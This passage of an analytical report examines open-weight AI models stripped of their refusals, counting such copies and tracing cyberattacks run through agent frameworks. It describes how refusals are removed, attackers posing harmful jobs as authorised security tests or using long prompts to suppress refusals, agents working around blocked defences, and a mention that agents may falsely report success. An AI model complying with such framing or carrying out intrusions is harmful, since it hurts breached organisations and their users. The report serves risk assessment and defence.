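Trained refusals matter so much here because the other safeguards usually stay on the developer's servers. The Chinese company Z.ai, which released the open-weight model GLM-5.3 in August 2026, said it had added several layers of protection. The wire reporters Baptista and Chen list systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. People who run the downloaded model on their own machines can skip the screening and monitoring, which leaves only the training.

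Removing a model's refusals counts as preparation rather than misuse prompting, because nobody has yet asked the model for anything. Records of copies without refusals can therefore show how soon such a model becomes available, but they are much weaker evidence of what people then ask it to do.

### Counting the copies

For *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the AI security company 10a Labs searched a large public site for models and datasets published between January 2024 and early March 2026. It searched by keyword and checked accounts known to make models with their safeguards removed, which produced 17,727 candidates. GPT-5 sorted these into categories and discarded about 30 percent as irrelevant, leaving 12,360 repositories (pages that each hold the files for a model or dataset).

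Of these, 3,471 were originals, whose makers had removed the refusals themselves. Another 8,164 were copies of existing stripped models, compressed to run on ordinary computers. The other 725 were mixtures of several models, or datasets that the classifier labelled malicious.

An earlier count, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025), found 8,608 repositories of apparently uncensored models from 1,303 accounts up to 9 September 2025. Sokhansanj, an engineer and lawyer at Drexel University, searched names, tags and descriptions for words that suggest missing safeguards, then filtered out other kinds of AI such as image generators. He tested only 20 of the models to see whether they had lost their refusals. His search terms included "roleplay", which could also describe a fiction-writing model that still has its safeguards.

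Journalists have published two more recent figures. *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (WYSU, 2026), a report by the American broadcaster NPR, puts the number of models altered by one common method at over 6,000, compared with about 600 in 2024. It cites research by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the Department of Homeland Security, which found that this method now accounts for more models stripped of safeguards than all others. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026), an article for the news site Transformer, reports more than 6,500 in July 2026.

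| Source | Period | What the figure includes | Number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sokhansanj | to September 2025 | repositories matching keywords | 8,608 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | originals, repackaged copies, mixtures and datasets | 12,360 |
| 10a Labs | January 2024 to March 2026 | originals only | 3,471 |
| WYSU (NPR) | 2026 | models altered by one method | over 6,000 |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | models with any of three labels | over 6,500 |

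These figures overlap, so adding them would count many models twice. Their definitions also differ, so the drop from 12,360 to about 6,500 does not mean that models stripped of safeguards became rarer. The tenfold rise that NPR reports is better evidence of growth because it compares the same kind of model at two dates.

All the counts contain errors. 10a Labs relied on a single pass by GPT-5, had no person check the results, and did not measure how often the classifier was wrong. Thirty percent of its candidates were irrelevant, which suggests that counts based on keywords alone may be too high. If the same share of Sokhansanj's 8,608 repositories were irrelevant, his count would be about 2,600 too high. But both studies also missed private copies, copies on sites they did not search, and copies whose names don't indicate that safeguards were removed.

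Even by the higher counts, copies without safeguards are a small part of open AI. When Sokhansanj finished collecting, the site held more than 2 million models, and the 8,608 copies he found were about 0.4 percent of them. He traced 43.1 million downloads of these copies, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular small model. Downloads may also outnumber users, since a person who works on rented machines may download the same model many times.

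Most of these models are also small. In the 10a Labs data, 41 percent had between 3 and 8 billion parameters, a size that runs on a laptop or a gaming computer. The prediction is about systems capable enough to be dangerous, and a count made up mostly of small models is weak evidence of how many copies of the strongest models exist without safeguards.

### What an automated tool changed

Until late 2025, removing a model's refusals took some understanding of how it worked inside. Then a programmer published a tool that automated the job. According to 10a Labs, makers published about 89 original models with their refusals removed each month in the 22 months before the tool's release, and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after it. The number of accounts that had made at least one such model rose from roughly 640 to 1,055.

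The tool probably caused most, but not all, of this increase. It accounted for 54 percent of new originals in early 2026. If its share was similar throughout the period, people using other methods still made about 155 models a month, well above the earlier 89. This is likely partly because 89 is an average over nearly two years in which production was growing. People may also have used the tool to make some of the 155, since 10a Labs could not identify a method for 21 percent of originals. But Sokhansanj observed that growth had begun to slow by August 2025, so the later jump doesn't look like a continuation of the old trend.

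In May 2026, the Financial Times used such a tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in less than ten minutes without specialist hardware, according to *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, the Irish Times' reprint of the newspaper's article. The altered model answered questions that the original had refused, including one about a lethal poison. The newspaper also tested stripped models with Alice, an AI safety company. One, a version of Google's Gemma 3, responded to a question about releasing a toxic gas indoors, wrote code to steal credit card details, and produced stories describing child sexual abuse.

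Reporters removed the safeguards themselves, which is good evidence of how easy this has become. Their reporting is weaker evidence of danger, because it described individual answers without giving a success rate or an expert's opinion on whether the answers were right.

The tool's author told the Financial Times that people had made more than 3,500 models with it and downloaded them 13 million times. Nobody appears to have checked these numbers. The 10a Labs figures imply that people had made only about 800 original models with the tool by early March. Two more months of production would explain part of the difference, and the author may have included repackaged copies, which 10a Labs counted separately.

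### Whether a stripped copy complies

A model advertised by its maker as unrestricted may still refuse unsafe requests, or may no longer work properly. Sokhansanj tested this by giving 50 unsafe requests, including one for a phishing script aimed at elderly people, to 20 modified models and five ordinary ones. On average, the modified models complied at least partly with 80.0 percent of the requests, and the ordinary ones with 19.2 percent. Sokhansanj used GPT-5 to mark the answers, and in a sample of 300, its marks matched his own on whether the model had complied 99.7 percent of the time.

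One of the five ordinary models, a DeepSeek model with weak safety training, complied 39 percent of the time, so the other four averaged about 14 percent. The headline figures therefore, if anything, understate the difference between modified and ordinary models. But many of the requests were unsafe only legally. One was for a poem praising Tibetan independence or Taiwan's sovereignty, which would break Chinese rules on AI but would not endanger anybody. Only a handful of the 50 requests were direct requests for harmful instructions. Compliance with those rose from practically zero in the ordinary models to more than 75 percent in the modified ones.

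Compliance did not depend on a model's size, and some models with 14 billion parameters complied as often as one with 70 billion. This does not make them equally dangerous, because a compliance rate does not measure whether the answers are useful. A small model may comply but give confident, wrong instructions, and somebody who follows them may fail.

Altering the weights can also damage a model. About 3 percent of the modified models' answers were errors or nonsense, while the ordinary models produced none. Sokhansanj concludes that malicious users can have a model that is both capable and compliant. His test supports this only in part, because it contained only unsafe requests and did not measure whether the answers were accurate.

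Researchers at Anthropic provide better evidence from a much stronger model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) examined the model and made a version without its safeguards. Stokel-Walker reports that this version complied with every harmful request in one set of tests, and Kumari (2026), in *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus*, reports that it could still do most of its normal tasks. Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it would be useful for other laboratories to repeat the test.

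Removing the safeguards may not have added much in this case. Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past the safeguards of the unaltered GLM-5.3 in 64 to 100 percent of their simulated attempts. If a model's safeguards are that easy to bypass, a malicious user has little need for a copy without them. Such a copy mainly saves effort, and it saves more when the original refuses reliably.

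### From release to first copy

The shortest reported gap between a model's release and the removal of its refusals is 90 minutes, for Google's Gemma 4. The tool's author told the Financial Times that he had done this himself. His claim is believable, since the newspaper took less than ten minutes to remove the refusals from Llama 3.3, but it is self-reported. The 90 minutes also ends when he had altered the model, and other people may not have been able to download the result until later.

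The first known copy of GLM-5.3 without safeguards took longer to appear. On Friday 14 August 2026, Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai would hold back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reported in September that a startup in Palo Alto had begun selling access to a version without safeguards on a Monday. If Z.ai released the weights on schedule, the startup launched between three days and a month later. Somebody may have made a free copy sooner.

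Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, provides a firmer upper limit on the lag. The company had hosted the model since October and had promised to publish the weights. It released them on 4 November, according to Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro*. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) confirmed the release the next morning. By 11 November, Stokel-Walker had found an account advertising an "unrestricted" version. The lag was therefore at most seven days if the version works as advertised, which he did not test.

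Few people could run that copy at home. Kimi K3.1 Pro has 2.8 trillion parameters, about 350 times as many as a typical stripped model. The Chinese technology report *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, from IT之家, puts the files at about 5.6 terabytes, or 1.4 terabytes after heavy compression, and says a single machine with consumer graphics cards could hardly run them. Moonshot had also left cybersecurity data out of the training to limit misuse, and removing refusals does not restore that knowledge.

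These three cases show how quickly copies without safeguards appeared, whereas the release lag in the first section runs until somebody documents misuse. The cases are a biased sample, because people remove safeguards from the models that interest them and journalists write about the famous ones.

The repository data suggest, though, that stripping safeguards from new models has become routine. Sokhansanj saw production of stripped models rise after major model families came out in 2023, although he judged this from a chart and did not test it statistically. One account in the 10a Labs data stripped models from 72 families in 79 days, or nearly one family a day. Makers also use whatever models are available. Models of Chinese origin rose from 1 percent of new repositories in early 2024 to 55 percent by the second quarter of 2025. 10a Labs attributes this change to the spread of Alibaba's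 Qwen models, not to a preference for Chinese models.

A developer who publishes the weights of a popular model should expect a copy without safeguards to appear within days, perhaps within hours. The evidence does not support such a specific estimate for an obscure model or one too large for hobbyists.

### Why copies outlast removal

Deleting a model's page does not delete the files people have already saved, and anyone who has them can republish them under another name.

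Often somebody has already redistributed a stripped model in compressed form. 10a Labs found 2.4 compressed copies for every original, usually made by someone other than the original's maker. Only 24 percent of those who made stripped models also repackaged them. One maker's 192 originals account for about 1,800 of the copies. The remaining originals averaged just under two copies each, and some presumably had none, so a site could probably still remove an unpopular stripped model by deleting one page.

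The account with the second-largest number of redistributions disappeared from the site after 10a Labs had collected its data, along with the account's 936 compressed models. 10a Labs states that copies of these models persist elsewhere, but does not say how many of the 936 it found again.

Repackaging is much more concentrated than production. Three accounts made 52 percent of the compressed redistributions, while 61 percent of makers published only one model each. 10a Labs infers that action against a few large redistributors would affect availability more than action against makers. Sokhansanj found that 20 accounts were responsible for 85.8 percent of downloads. Closing those accounts would inconvenience people who want a convenient version of a stripped model, but not for long, because the official weights would still be public and somebody could strip them again in minutes. The tool's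 author told NPR that he was already working to keep it accessible in case hosting sites take stripped models down.

### How hosting sites apply their rules

Hugging Face, the site that deleted GPT-4chan in 2022 and that OpenAI's models broke into in July 2026, has a content policy that prohibits models designed to disrupt systems, gain unauthorised access or generate malicious code. This covers only part of the problem, because a model without refusals can do these things even though its maker may not have designed it for them.

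In practice, Hugging Face seems to remove models based on how they are advertised, though not consistently. In early October 2026, according to Stokel-Walker, it took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name indicated that it was for offensive hacking. The uploader kept another GLM-5.3 with its safeguards stripped on the site, available to users who accept certain conditions. Its maker claims that it refuses only 7.5 percent of harmful requests. Other people's models also remained, including one advertised as "built for offensive cybersecurity" and as having written working ransomware in tests. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about why it had removed one model and left the others.

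If enforcement depends on the description on a model's page, a maker can comply by rewriting it without changing the model. That would still have some value, because casual users would find such models harder to recognise. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that determined criminals could remove a model's safeguards themselves, but that offering such a model to everybody is a different matter.

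The code-sharing site GitHub told the Financial Times that it bans content that directly supports active attacks but allows code that could help someone develop malware, because such code has educational value. Google responded to the newspaper's tests by calling the removal of refusals a known technical challenge for all open models. Someone close to Meta said that the company assesses its models before release and withholds any that pose a "catastrophic" risk it cannot sufficiently reduce. Of these measures, only withholding the weights works against a determined person, because it happens before anyone has a copy.

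### Paid access

The Palo Alto startup hosts its version of GLM-5.3 without safeguards, so paying customers don't need powerful hardware of their own. It advertises AI that "doesn't say no" and, in a post that Gizmodo quotes, offers the hacking and security-testing work "other models refuse to do". The startup says its version keeps all of the original model's reasoning and coding ability.

A spokesperson for the startup told Gizmodo that its models won't generate text describing child sexual abuse or self-harm. Like any host, the startup could also log requests and ban customers. But it may not use that power against people planning crimes, and it advertises to people who dislike refusals.

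Services that host models stripped of their safeguards used to be rare. When Sokhansanj checked a large marketplace for hosted models in October 2025, he found one such model among 529. 10a Labs describes another company that commissioned a stripped model from a well-known hobbyist and sold access to it. Volunteers then republished that model 73 times as free files.

Gizmodo found no US federal policy that requires specific safeguards, and the government's voluntary scheme for checking new models exempts open-source ones. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called it "alarming" that American companies can sell access to dangerous capabilities without regulation. A licence may restrict sellers slightly. According to Metro Libre, Moonshot's terms for Kimi K3.1 Pro let anyone modify and redistribute the model, but a company that offers it as a service needs a separate agreement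 if it earns more than $20 million a year, a condition that would not affect a small startup.

### What people want them for

People have many reasons to want a model that does not refuse. Some write fiction or pornography, some want privacy, and some test computer security for a living. Gizmodo reports that many customers complained when Anthropic's Fable 5 refused harmless questions about cybersecurity and biology. The tool's author objects on principle to a few companies deciding what everyone may ask. Samuel Hunter of NCITE told NPR that police might use an altered model to simulate terrorist attacks.

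Hugging Face had the same trouble after the July attack. ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla* reports that, according to co-founder Thomas Wolf, the company tried to analyse the attack with several closed models, but their safety restrictions blocked the work. The victim of an intrusion may need to ask a model very similar questions to the intruder's. Hugging Face finally used an open model that it could adapt.

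Evidence of bad intentions is harder to collect, because when someone runs a model on their own computer, no one else receives a record of its use. NPR found scattered accounts, including one from a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have researched explosives with an "uncensored" AI.

The most systematic evidence comes from software that other people have built around stripped models. 10a Labs found 1,643 such applications in public code and classed 411 of them, or 25 percent, as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for hacking, fraud, making malware, or content that specifically exploits the absence of safeguards. It classed the other 1,232 as ambiguous because they could serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. Of all the applications, 37 percent were general chatbots, 16 percent were cybersecurity tools, and 16 percent were for document processing.

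The split has no category for innocent applications. A program that summarises documents with a stripped model counts as ambiguous, even if its developer chose the model because it was easy to install. The malicious group may also be too broad, because content that exploits the absence of safeguards could include legal pornography. GPT-5 sorted the applications and no human checked the results, so the 25 percent figure is rough.

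Still, the 411 applications are the closest thing in these counts to misuse prompting. 10a Labs observes that developers of hacking applications generally did not alter the model any further. They made it malicious through the instructions and tools they supplied, so someone had written down what the model should do. It is unknown how often anyone ran these programs against a real victim. The whole collection of 1,643 had about 11,600 stars, a kind of public bookmark, or roughly seven each, so most probably had few users.

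Developers were publishing about 30 applications a month in mid-2024 and between 140 and 188 a month by late 2025. This growth began in mid-2025, before the automated tool existed, and 10a Labs links it to easier ways of installing stripped models rather than to the number available. One stripped family powered 30 percent of the applications. Because someone with a harmful request needs only one suitable model, a stripped copy of a much more capable model could help that person far more than another thousand stripped copies of small models, which would add little.

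## Documented attacks that used open models

A quarter of the applications 10a Labs found built around stripped models were explicitly malicious, but their code does not show whether anyone used them on a victim. Evidence of real attacks comes from security companies and police forces, which study victims' networks, attackers' servers and sometimes the attackers' exchanges with a model. Most of this evidence dates from 2026. Investigators did not report a stripped copy in any of the main cases. The attackers apparently used ordinary versions of open-weight models, at least once through a hosted service, and the models followed most of their instructions.

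### Criminal chatbots and early malware

In 2023, sellers on criminal marketplaces began offering chatbots such as WormGPT and FraudGPT. Recorded Future's *Emerging AI Threats* describes them as tools trained for malicious activity and aimed at buyers who lack the skill to modify a commercial product. The sellers evidently expected demand, but their advertisements do not show what buyers did with the tools.

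Better evidence of use came in November 2025, when Google described malware that, unlike ordinary malware, uses a language model to write some of its instructions while it is running. One such program, PROMPTSTEAL, which other researchers call LameHug, got its commands from a model through Hugging Face's hosted service. According to Mynavi News' *AIを悪用するマルウェア登場、オンデマンドでコード生成* (2025), APT28, a hacking group believed to be backed by the Russian state, used PROMPTSTEAL against Ukraine. Google's analysts thought its makers were still developing it.

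Agent frameworks for hackers appeared at about the same time. Companies pay *penetration testers* to break into their systems and report the weaknesses, and programmers have built frameworks that let a model do this work. Criminals can use the same frameworks to attack systems without permission. HexStrike AI, an early example, connects models such as Claude and GPT to more than 150 security tools. SC Media's *HexStrike AI pentesting framework abused to exploit Citrix vulnerabilities* (2025) reported that criminals were already using it about two weeks after the release of version 6.0, but the only evidence it gave was forum posts in which people discussed using the framework to find and attack vulnerable systems. HexStrike AI's developers replied that they had built it for defenders.

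### An operator called knaithe

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, produced the first detailed record of an attacker handing a whole operation to an open-weight model. The attacker, known as knaithe, already worked with software vulnerabilities and ran an automated news service about them. The researchers place knaithe in Zhuhai, China.

For the autonomous attacks, knaithe used Hermes Agent, an open-source agent framework, with a DeepSeek model to do the reasoning. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, but knaithe sent requests to the company's own servers. DeepSeek could therefore have stopped the operation, just as OpenAI could have stopped ChaosGPT. Unit 42 does not say which version of the model knaithe used.

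Unit 42's text dates the best-preserved session to 7 May 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI to Orchestrate Vulnerability Exploits* reproduces a figure from the same investigation with a caption that gives 5 May. knaithe assigned the task through Telegram, a messaging service, and Unit 42 recovered no further instructions.

The agent began with a program for building AI applications. It downloaded published attack code, found 84 installations of the program on the internet, and identified one that ran a vulnerable version. The attack failed because of how the owner had configured that installation. The agent then judged the program too rare to be worth more effort. It surveyed ten families of products, searched for popular attack code, and settled on a workflow program with 25,209 installations in China. It sampled about 100 of these, contacted roughly 40, and found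 three running vulnerable versions. Neither those three nor any of the more than 50 others it tried next met the conditions the attack code needed. The session record ends there, with no successful break-in.

knaithe had more success using conventional methods. In separate operations, the operator stole data from three organisations and ran commands on 11 installations of another program. One of the three was a government body in Malaysia, which knaithe attacked over several days. Including the autonomous attempts, the operator tried to break into more than 460 targets. The Hacker News' *Chinese Hacker Commands DeepSeek via Telegram to Launch Autonomous Attacks* (2026) noticed that Unit 42 had listed both groups of successes in one place but elsewhere said it could confirm only three successful attacks in the whole campaign. The current text of the Unit 42 report counts both groups as confirmed.

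The operation came to light because knaithe told the agent to start a file server, and the agent started it in knaithe's home directory instead of an isolated folder. Anyone who found the server could read the target lists, passwords for AI services and logs of the autonomous sessions. knaithe had otherwise been careful, emptying directories of attack code after use.

Unit 42 argues that the autonomous attacks failed narrowly, because they would have succeeded against targets with weaker settings. This is true, but the agent spent the session searching well over a hundred systems for such targets and found none. The researchers also credit the agent with doing hundreds of hours of manual analysis in minutes. That comparison seems generous, because knaithe's conventional operations also used automated scanners. The agent's change of plan was more novel. It abandoned one target because few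 people used it and chose another, which a scanner does not do.

### Whether Western models refused knaithe

Several accounts of the case present it as a success for Western companies' safeguards. In the OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026), a summary labeled as AI-generated states that Western platforms refused offensive tasks. Forkast wrote that the controls on Claude and OpenAI's models had effectively blocked the operator's attempts.

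The evidence for Claude does not support this. Unit 42 found ten entries from three sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The entries were checks on which model was connected, connection tests and one request to install software, none of which Claude had reason to refuse.

The evidence for OpenAI is stronger. The company told Unit 42 that its safeguards had refused requests that violated its policies, and that it had disabled an account it believed was linked to the campaign before Unit 42 shared its findings. OpenAI has an interest in saying so, but only it has the records, because knaithe had turned off local storage of conversations with Codex, OpenAI's programming agent.

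knaithe had also given Codex, a Western model, full access to several directories of attack code. Unit 42 calls the overlap between those directories and the successful campaigns "notable", but could not confirm that Codex did any work there. If it did, it may have contributed to the successful attacks, whereas the attacks run by the permissive Chinese model failed.

In its conclusion, Unit 42 infers that Western safeguards "likely" led knaithe to choose DeepSeek. This is a reasonable guess, but elsewhere in the report Unit 42 interprets knaithe's limited use of Western tools as comparing products. Price and convenience could also explain the choice. To make the activity harder to trace, knaithe reached Claude and Codex only through a third-party relay, but could connect to DeepSeek directly.

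### Twenty-five operations with Cairn

In August and September 2026, Chinese-speaking attackers had much better results with Cairn, another open-source framework for penetration testing. Unit 42 also investigated this campaign, and Help Net Security's *Attackers breached 10 organizations with an open-source AI pentest framework* summarises its findings. The attackers ran 25 operations against at least 19 organisations and gained unauthorised access to, or extracted data from, ten of them.

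In each Cairn cycle, the model reviews the facts it has established, chooses one action and carries it out, and Cairn records the result as a new fact. This repeats until the model judges that it has reached the goal or run out of options, or until the operator stops it. The attackers often supplied little more than a target's internet address and a one-line goal. Some operations lasted 20 minutes and others more than 50 hours.

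Thirteen of the operations used GLM 5.2 from Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Eight used DeepSeek V4 Flash, and four used the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro. The attackers seem to have compared the models, since they switched to Pro to retry targets that had withstood Flash. Help Net Security does not break down the successes by model, so its report does not show whether the switch helped. It also does not say whether the attackers ran the weights themselves or paid a company to host them.

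Neither company's models refused any of the requests. The attackers presented each job as an authorised security test, a claim that a model cannot easily check. Real penetration testers make the same claim truthfully, and their requests look almost identical.

The targets included seven organisations in the supply chain for semiconductors and advanced manufacturing, three in defence or defence policy, and four concerned with human rights and civil society. At an American teachers' union, Cairn logged access to more than a million member records. At a semiconductor company, the attackers created administrator accounts that would let them return. They also went beyond spying by overwriting a document that members of an industry standards body were using in a vote. Unit 42 assesses with moderate confidence that the campaign gathered intelligence for Chinese interests.

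People still did some of the work. For one target, somebody had supplied the addresses of its remote-access systems and shared passwords for them before the model started. i24NEWS's *هجوم سيبراني غير مسبوق؟* reports that the operators could also give directions as the model worked. The case is evidence of what a model can do for a prepared attacker, not of a model breaking into ten organisations from a one-sentence prompt for each.

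The models attacked familiar weaknesses, such as poor passwords and flaws that the software's makers had already published. Unit 42 therefore concludes that AI increased the volume and coverage of the attacks but not their complexity. This is reassuring for organisations that keep their software up to date, but for others, volume is a large part of the danger. Hacking used to take an operator's full attention, whereas here one person or a small team tried to break into 19 organisations within two weeks.

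Suppose, as an invented example, that an attacker has a 5 percent chance of breaching each target, independently of the others. An attacker who can attack five targets in two weeks has a 23 percent chance of at least one success. With 19 targets, the chance is 62 percent, even though the attacker is no more skilful. The argument from numbers was based on how many people are willing to attempt an attack, and an agent also increases how many attempts each of them can make.

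### Operation Snowball

In a post of 8 November 2026, the research group Malbear Labs described an agent that had spent more than two weeks attacking a European telecommunications company and 13 organisations that used its data centre and cloud services. Malbear called the campaign Operation Snowball. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the researchers found the campaign during a routine search for unprotected folders on the internet. The attacker's folder contained more than 70 transcripts of sessions with the agent and the agent's own reports.

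The attacker had built a framework around DeepSeek Flash and given the model very long instructions intended to stop it from refusing. According to Malbear, the transcripts contain no refusals. The operator's short messages, written in Chinese, specified which part of the network to attack and put three machines off limits, but mostly told the agent to continue or stop. The operator checked on it from time to time instead of supervising every step.

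The agent entered through a flaw in telephone software that the manufacturer had fixed in August. It then reached more machines through much older flaws, one from 2020 and another from 2013. When security software blocked one attack, the agent tried a different approach without being asked. When the defences blocked a tool it needed to move data, it wrote a replacement. An attacker using a fixed script would have had to intervene both times.

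The extent of the damage is less certain. The transcripts show the agent extracting dozens of sets of passwords and a healthcare organisation's directory of user accounts. The agent also reported reaching subscribers' billing records and a medical database that Malbear said held millions of patient records. Malbear does not say whether it checked these results with any victim, how much data left the network, or whether the attacker breached all 13 organisations.

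This matters because language models sometimes report success when they have failed, and an agent instructed to keep going may be especially prone to doing so. The reports of patient records might still be accurate, since the database reportedly still had its default password. Snowball is good evidence that a model worked for a criminal for weeks and broke into at least one company, but only fair evidence of how much it stole there.

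### ARTEX and the FBI's alert

By the time Malbear published, a framework called ARTEX had become the most widely reported tool of this kind. A developer using the name Autumn-27 released it on GitHub in July 2026. In an alert on 13 November, the FBI warned that various malicious actors had used it since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare and other sectors. Infosecurity Magazine's *FBI Highlights Growing Abuse of AI-Driven Pentesting Framework ARTEX* reports that in some intrusions, attackers gained privileged access less than three hours after first contact.

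ARTEX has no model of its own but can connect to closed models such as Claude and GPT, as well as to DeepSeek, GLM and Kimi. The FBI examined copies of ARTEX that attackers controlled and found that they mostly used DeepSeek's Flash models. According to the alert, attackers favoured these models because they were capable and cheap, and showed no visible safeguards against requests presented as security tests. None of these reasons depends on the weights being public, so a closed model with the same traits would have suited the attackers just as well.

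The most prominent user of ARTEX was a group that the security company CrowdStrike calls Vapor Panda and links to China. Over 11 days starting on 17 October, the group used ARTEX to attack more than 200 organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies, in at least 14 countries. Help Net Security's *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (2026) describes a main agent that assigned work to other agents, which planned and carried out the steps and saved what they learned in a shared record. ARTEX ran mostly on DeepSeek, along with a second commercial model that CrowdStrike could not identify. A person gave instructions in Chinese when the agents needed a decision.

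CrowdStrike has given two figures for how many of these attacks succeeded. In its report, the company confirmed that the attackers had been active inside nine organisations. It also told the news site CyberScoop that they had compromised about 140 (The Vanguard USA, *CrowdStrike*, 2026). The larger figure includes organisations where CrowdStrike saw signs of a successful intrusion but had only moderate confidence in them. The success rate in this case, the best known of its kind, is therefore between 4.5 and 70 percent.

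CrowdStrike's Adam Meyers said that a person typically enters up to 40 commands an hour, while ARTEX could enter more than 1,500. Many of those commands may have achieved nothing, but failed commands matter less to an attacker who doesn't have to type them.

ARTEX was also used in attacks with more ordinary motives. iAfrica's *FBI Warns AI Hacking Tool ARTEX Is Powering Fast, Automated Cyberattacks Worldwide* describes an attack on three South Korean banks in which the attacker combined ARTEX with Claude Code agents and exposed the personal data of about 67,000 people. South Korean police also arrested seven people suspected of stealing about 8.2 million records from more than 90 organisations, mostly with ARTEX. Arrests are valuable evidence because police may be able to establish who gave the instructions and why, which investigators usually cannot do by examining a distant server.

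In another incident, attackers used the backup service ConnectWise Cloud Backup to reach its customers. Infosecurity Magazine reports that they gained access to more than 2,250 of these customers' systems, but NDTV Profit's *AI-Powered Hacking Threat* says they attempted to sign in to that many. iAfrica also describes attempts and adds that the security company Huntress found at least 162 compromised customers. The smaller number is a better measure of confirmed harm because the larger one counts attempts.

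The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October after reports of abuse, and said the tool was only for authorised tests. Vapor Panda began its campaign nine days later. Modified versions, archived copies and a commercial edition remained in circulation, much as stripped models do after a site deletes them. In early November, researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed on the internet. Some may have belonged to legitimate testers, and a careful attacker would have hidden the panel, so this is not a count of attackers.

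Chinese-speaking attackers used another framework, CyberStrikeAI, in a smaller campaign that Kaspersky investigated. They broke into educational institutions in Africa and Latin America by hand and then installed a program controlled by CyberStrikeAI. According to Help Net Security, the attackers went from starting the agent to controlling administrator accounts for the whole network in three to four days.

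### An attack pipeline without an operator

Google published two surveys of criminals' use of AI about ten weeks apart. In the first, from September 2026, its analysts wrote that they had "not yet observed" attackers using fully autonomous pipelines against real targets, but they described one attacker who used AI agents to help steal thousands of passwords and other credentials in under six hours. According to Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026), the agents scanned for weaknesses and fixed problems as they arose.

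By November, the analysts had found a more autonomous framework, called exploit_agent, on an exposed server. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* explains that the framework compared popular web applications before and after their makers fixed a flaw, worked out what the flaw had been, wrote an attack and launched it at systems whose owners had not yet installed the fix. Google said this was the first time it had seen attackers automate the whole process without a human. The comments in one file were in Russian, and the data on the server suggested an interest in French media, entertainment and education websites.

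The server also held other hacking tools and data stolen from victims. Help Net Security does not link any particular theft to an attack that exploit_agent wrote by itself. One comment describes the passwords for the AI services as "pilot" passwords, so the operator may have been at an early stage. The finding shows that a criminal built and ran such a system, but it is weak evidence of how well the system worked.

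A person still made the harmful request, but only once, when building the system. After that, exploit_agent could attack each new flaw as software makers corrected it, and its operator did not have to choose each victim. This makes attempts difficult to count, because one instruction might lead to hundreds of attacks over several months.

exploit_agent is also the only one of these cases with a clear sign that an attacker ran a model on private hardware. It was connected to several leading commercial models and also to local ones, according to Help Net Security, though Google did not identify any of them. A provider could cut off the first kind. Nobody but the operator could switch off the second.

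Google's analysts describe several groups using open-source frameworks in real intrusions. Kumari reports in *Google flags first autonomous AI cyberattack, warns of growing threats* that one attacker used a modified version of the PentAGI framework to scan organisations in Asia between late August and early October. IT-Administrator's *Google warnt* adds that Google saw attackers use Cairn against the American aerospace industry, so the campaign Unit 42 investigated may not have been the only one to use that tool.

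The analysts write that, for now, these frameworks "trade stealth for velocity". They generate unusual traffic and leave recognisable traces in code, which helps defenders notice them. Investigators are therefore more likely to find attacks by noisy agents than by quiet ones, so the agents they describe may be clumsier than average.

The cost of good models and computing power also limits attackers, and Google's September survey named it as one of the main barriers. Criminals get around this by stealing other people's access to AI services and reselling it for between $0.10 and $25 per million tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge. In a single intrusion, Vapor Panda's planning agents read about 1.4 billion tokens. At those prices, the reading alone would cost between $140 and $35,000, so an attacker with a cheap supply could afford an intrusion that others could not.

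The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks* reports that Amazon's researchers used decoy systems to record a campaign between 3 October and 5 November, in which ARTEX users exploited stolen access to AI models to search for more. Stolen accounts also make it harder for a provider to ban attackers, because the accounts are in victims' names.

### From release to first attack

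These cases do not allow an estimate of the release lag for real attacks. The reports on knaithe, Vapor Panda and Snowball omit the model's exact version, so there is no release date to start from. The report on the Cairn campaign gives the versions but not their release dates. The table therefore also gives the lag for the agent framework, where the dates allow it.

| Case | Model | Where it ran | Model's release date | First logged misuse | Framework and its lag |
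|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HexStrike AI forum posts | not specified | not specified | missing | early September 2025 | HexStrike AI 6.0: about two weeks |
| knaithe | DeepSeek, version missing | DeepSeek's servers | missing | 7 May 2026 | Hermes Agent: release date missing |
| Cairn campaign | GLM 5.2, DeepSeek V4 Flash and V4 Pro | not stated | missing | August 2026 | Cairn: probably 100 days or more |
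| First known ARTEX attacks | various | mostly outside providers | missing | August 2026 | ARTEX: 1 to 61 days |
| Vapor Panda | DeepSeek, version missing, and one unidentified model | not stated | missing | 17 October 2026 | ARTEX: 78 to 108 days |
| Operation Snowball | DeepSeek Flash, version missing | not stated | missing | before 25 October 2026 | the attacker's own |
| exploit_agent | several, unidentified | partly on private hardware | missing | reported in November 2026 | the attacker's own |

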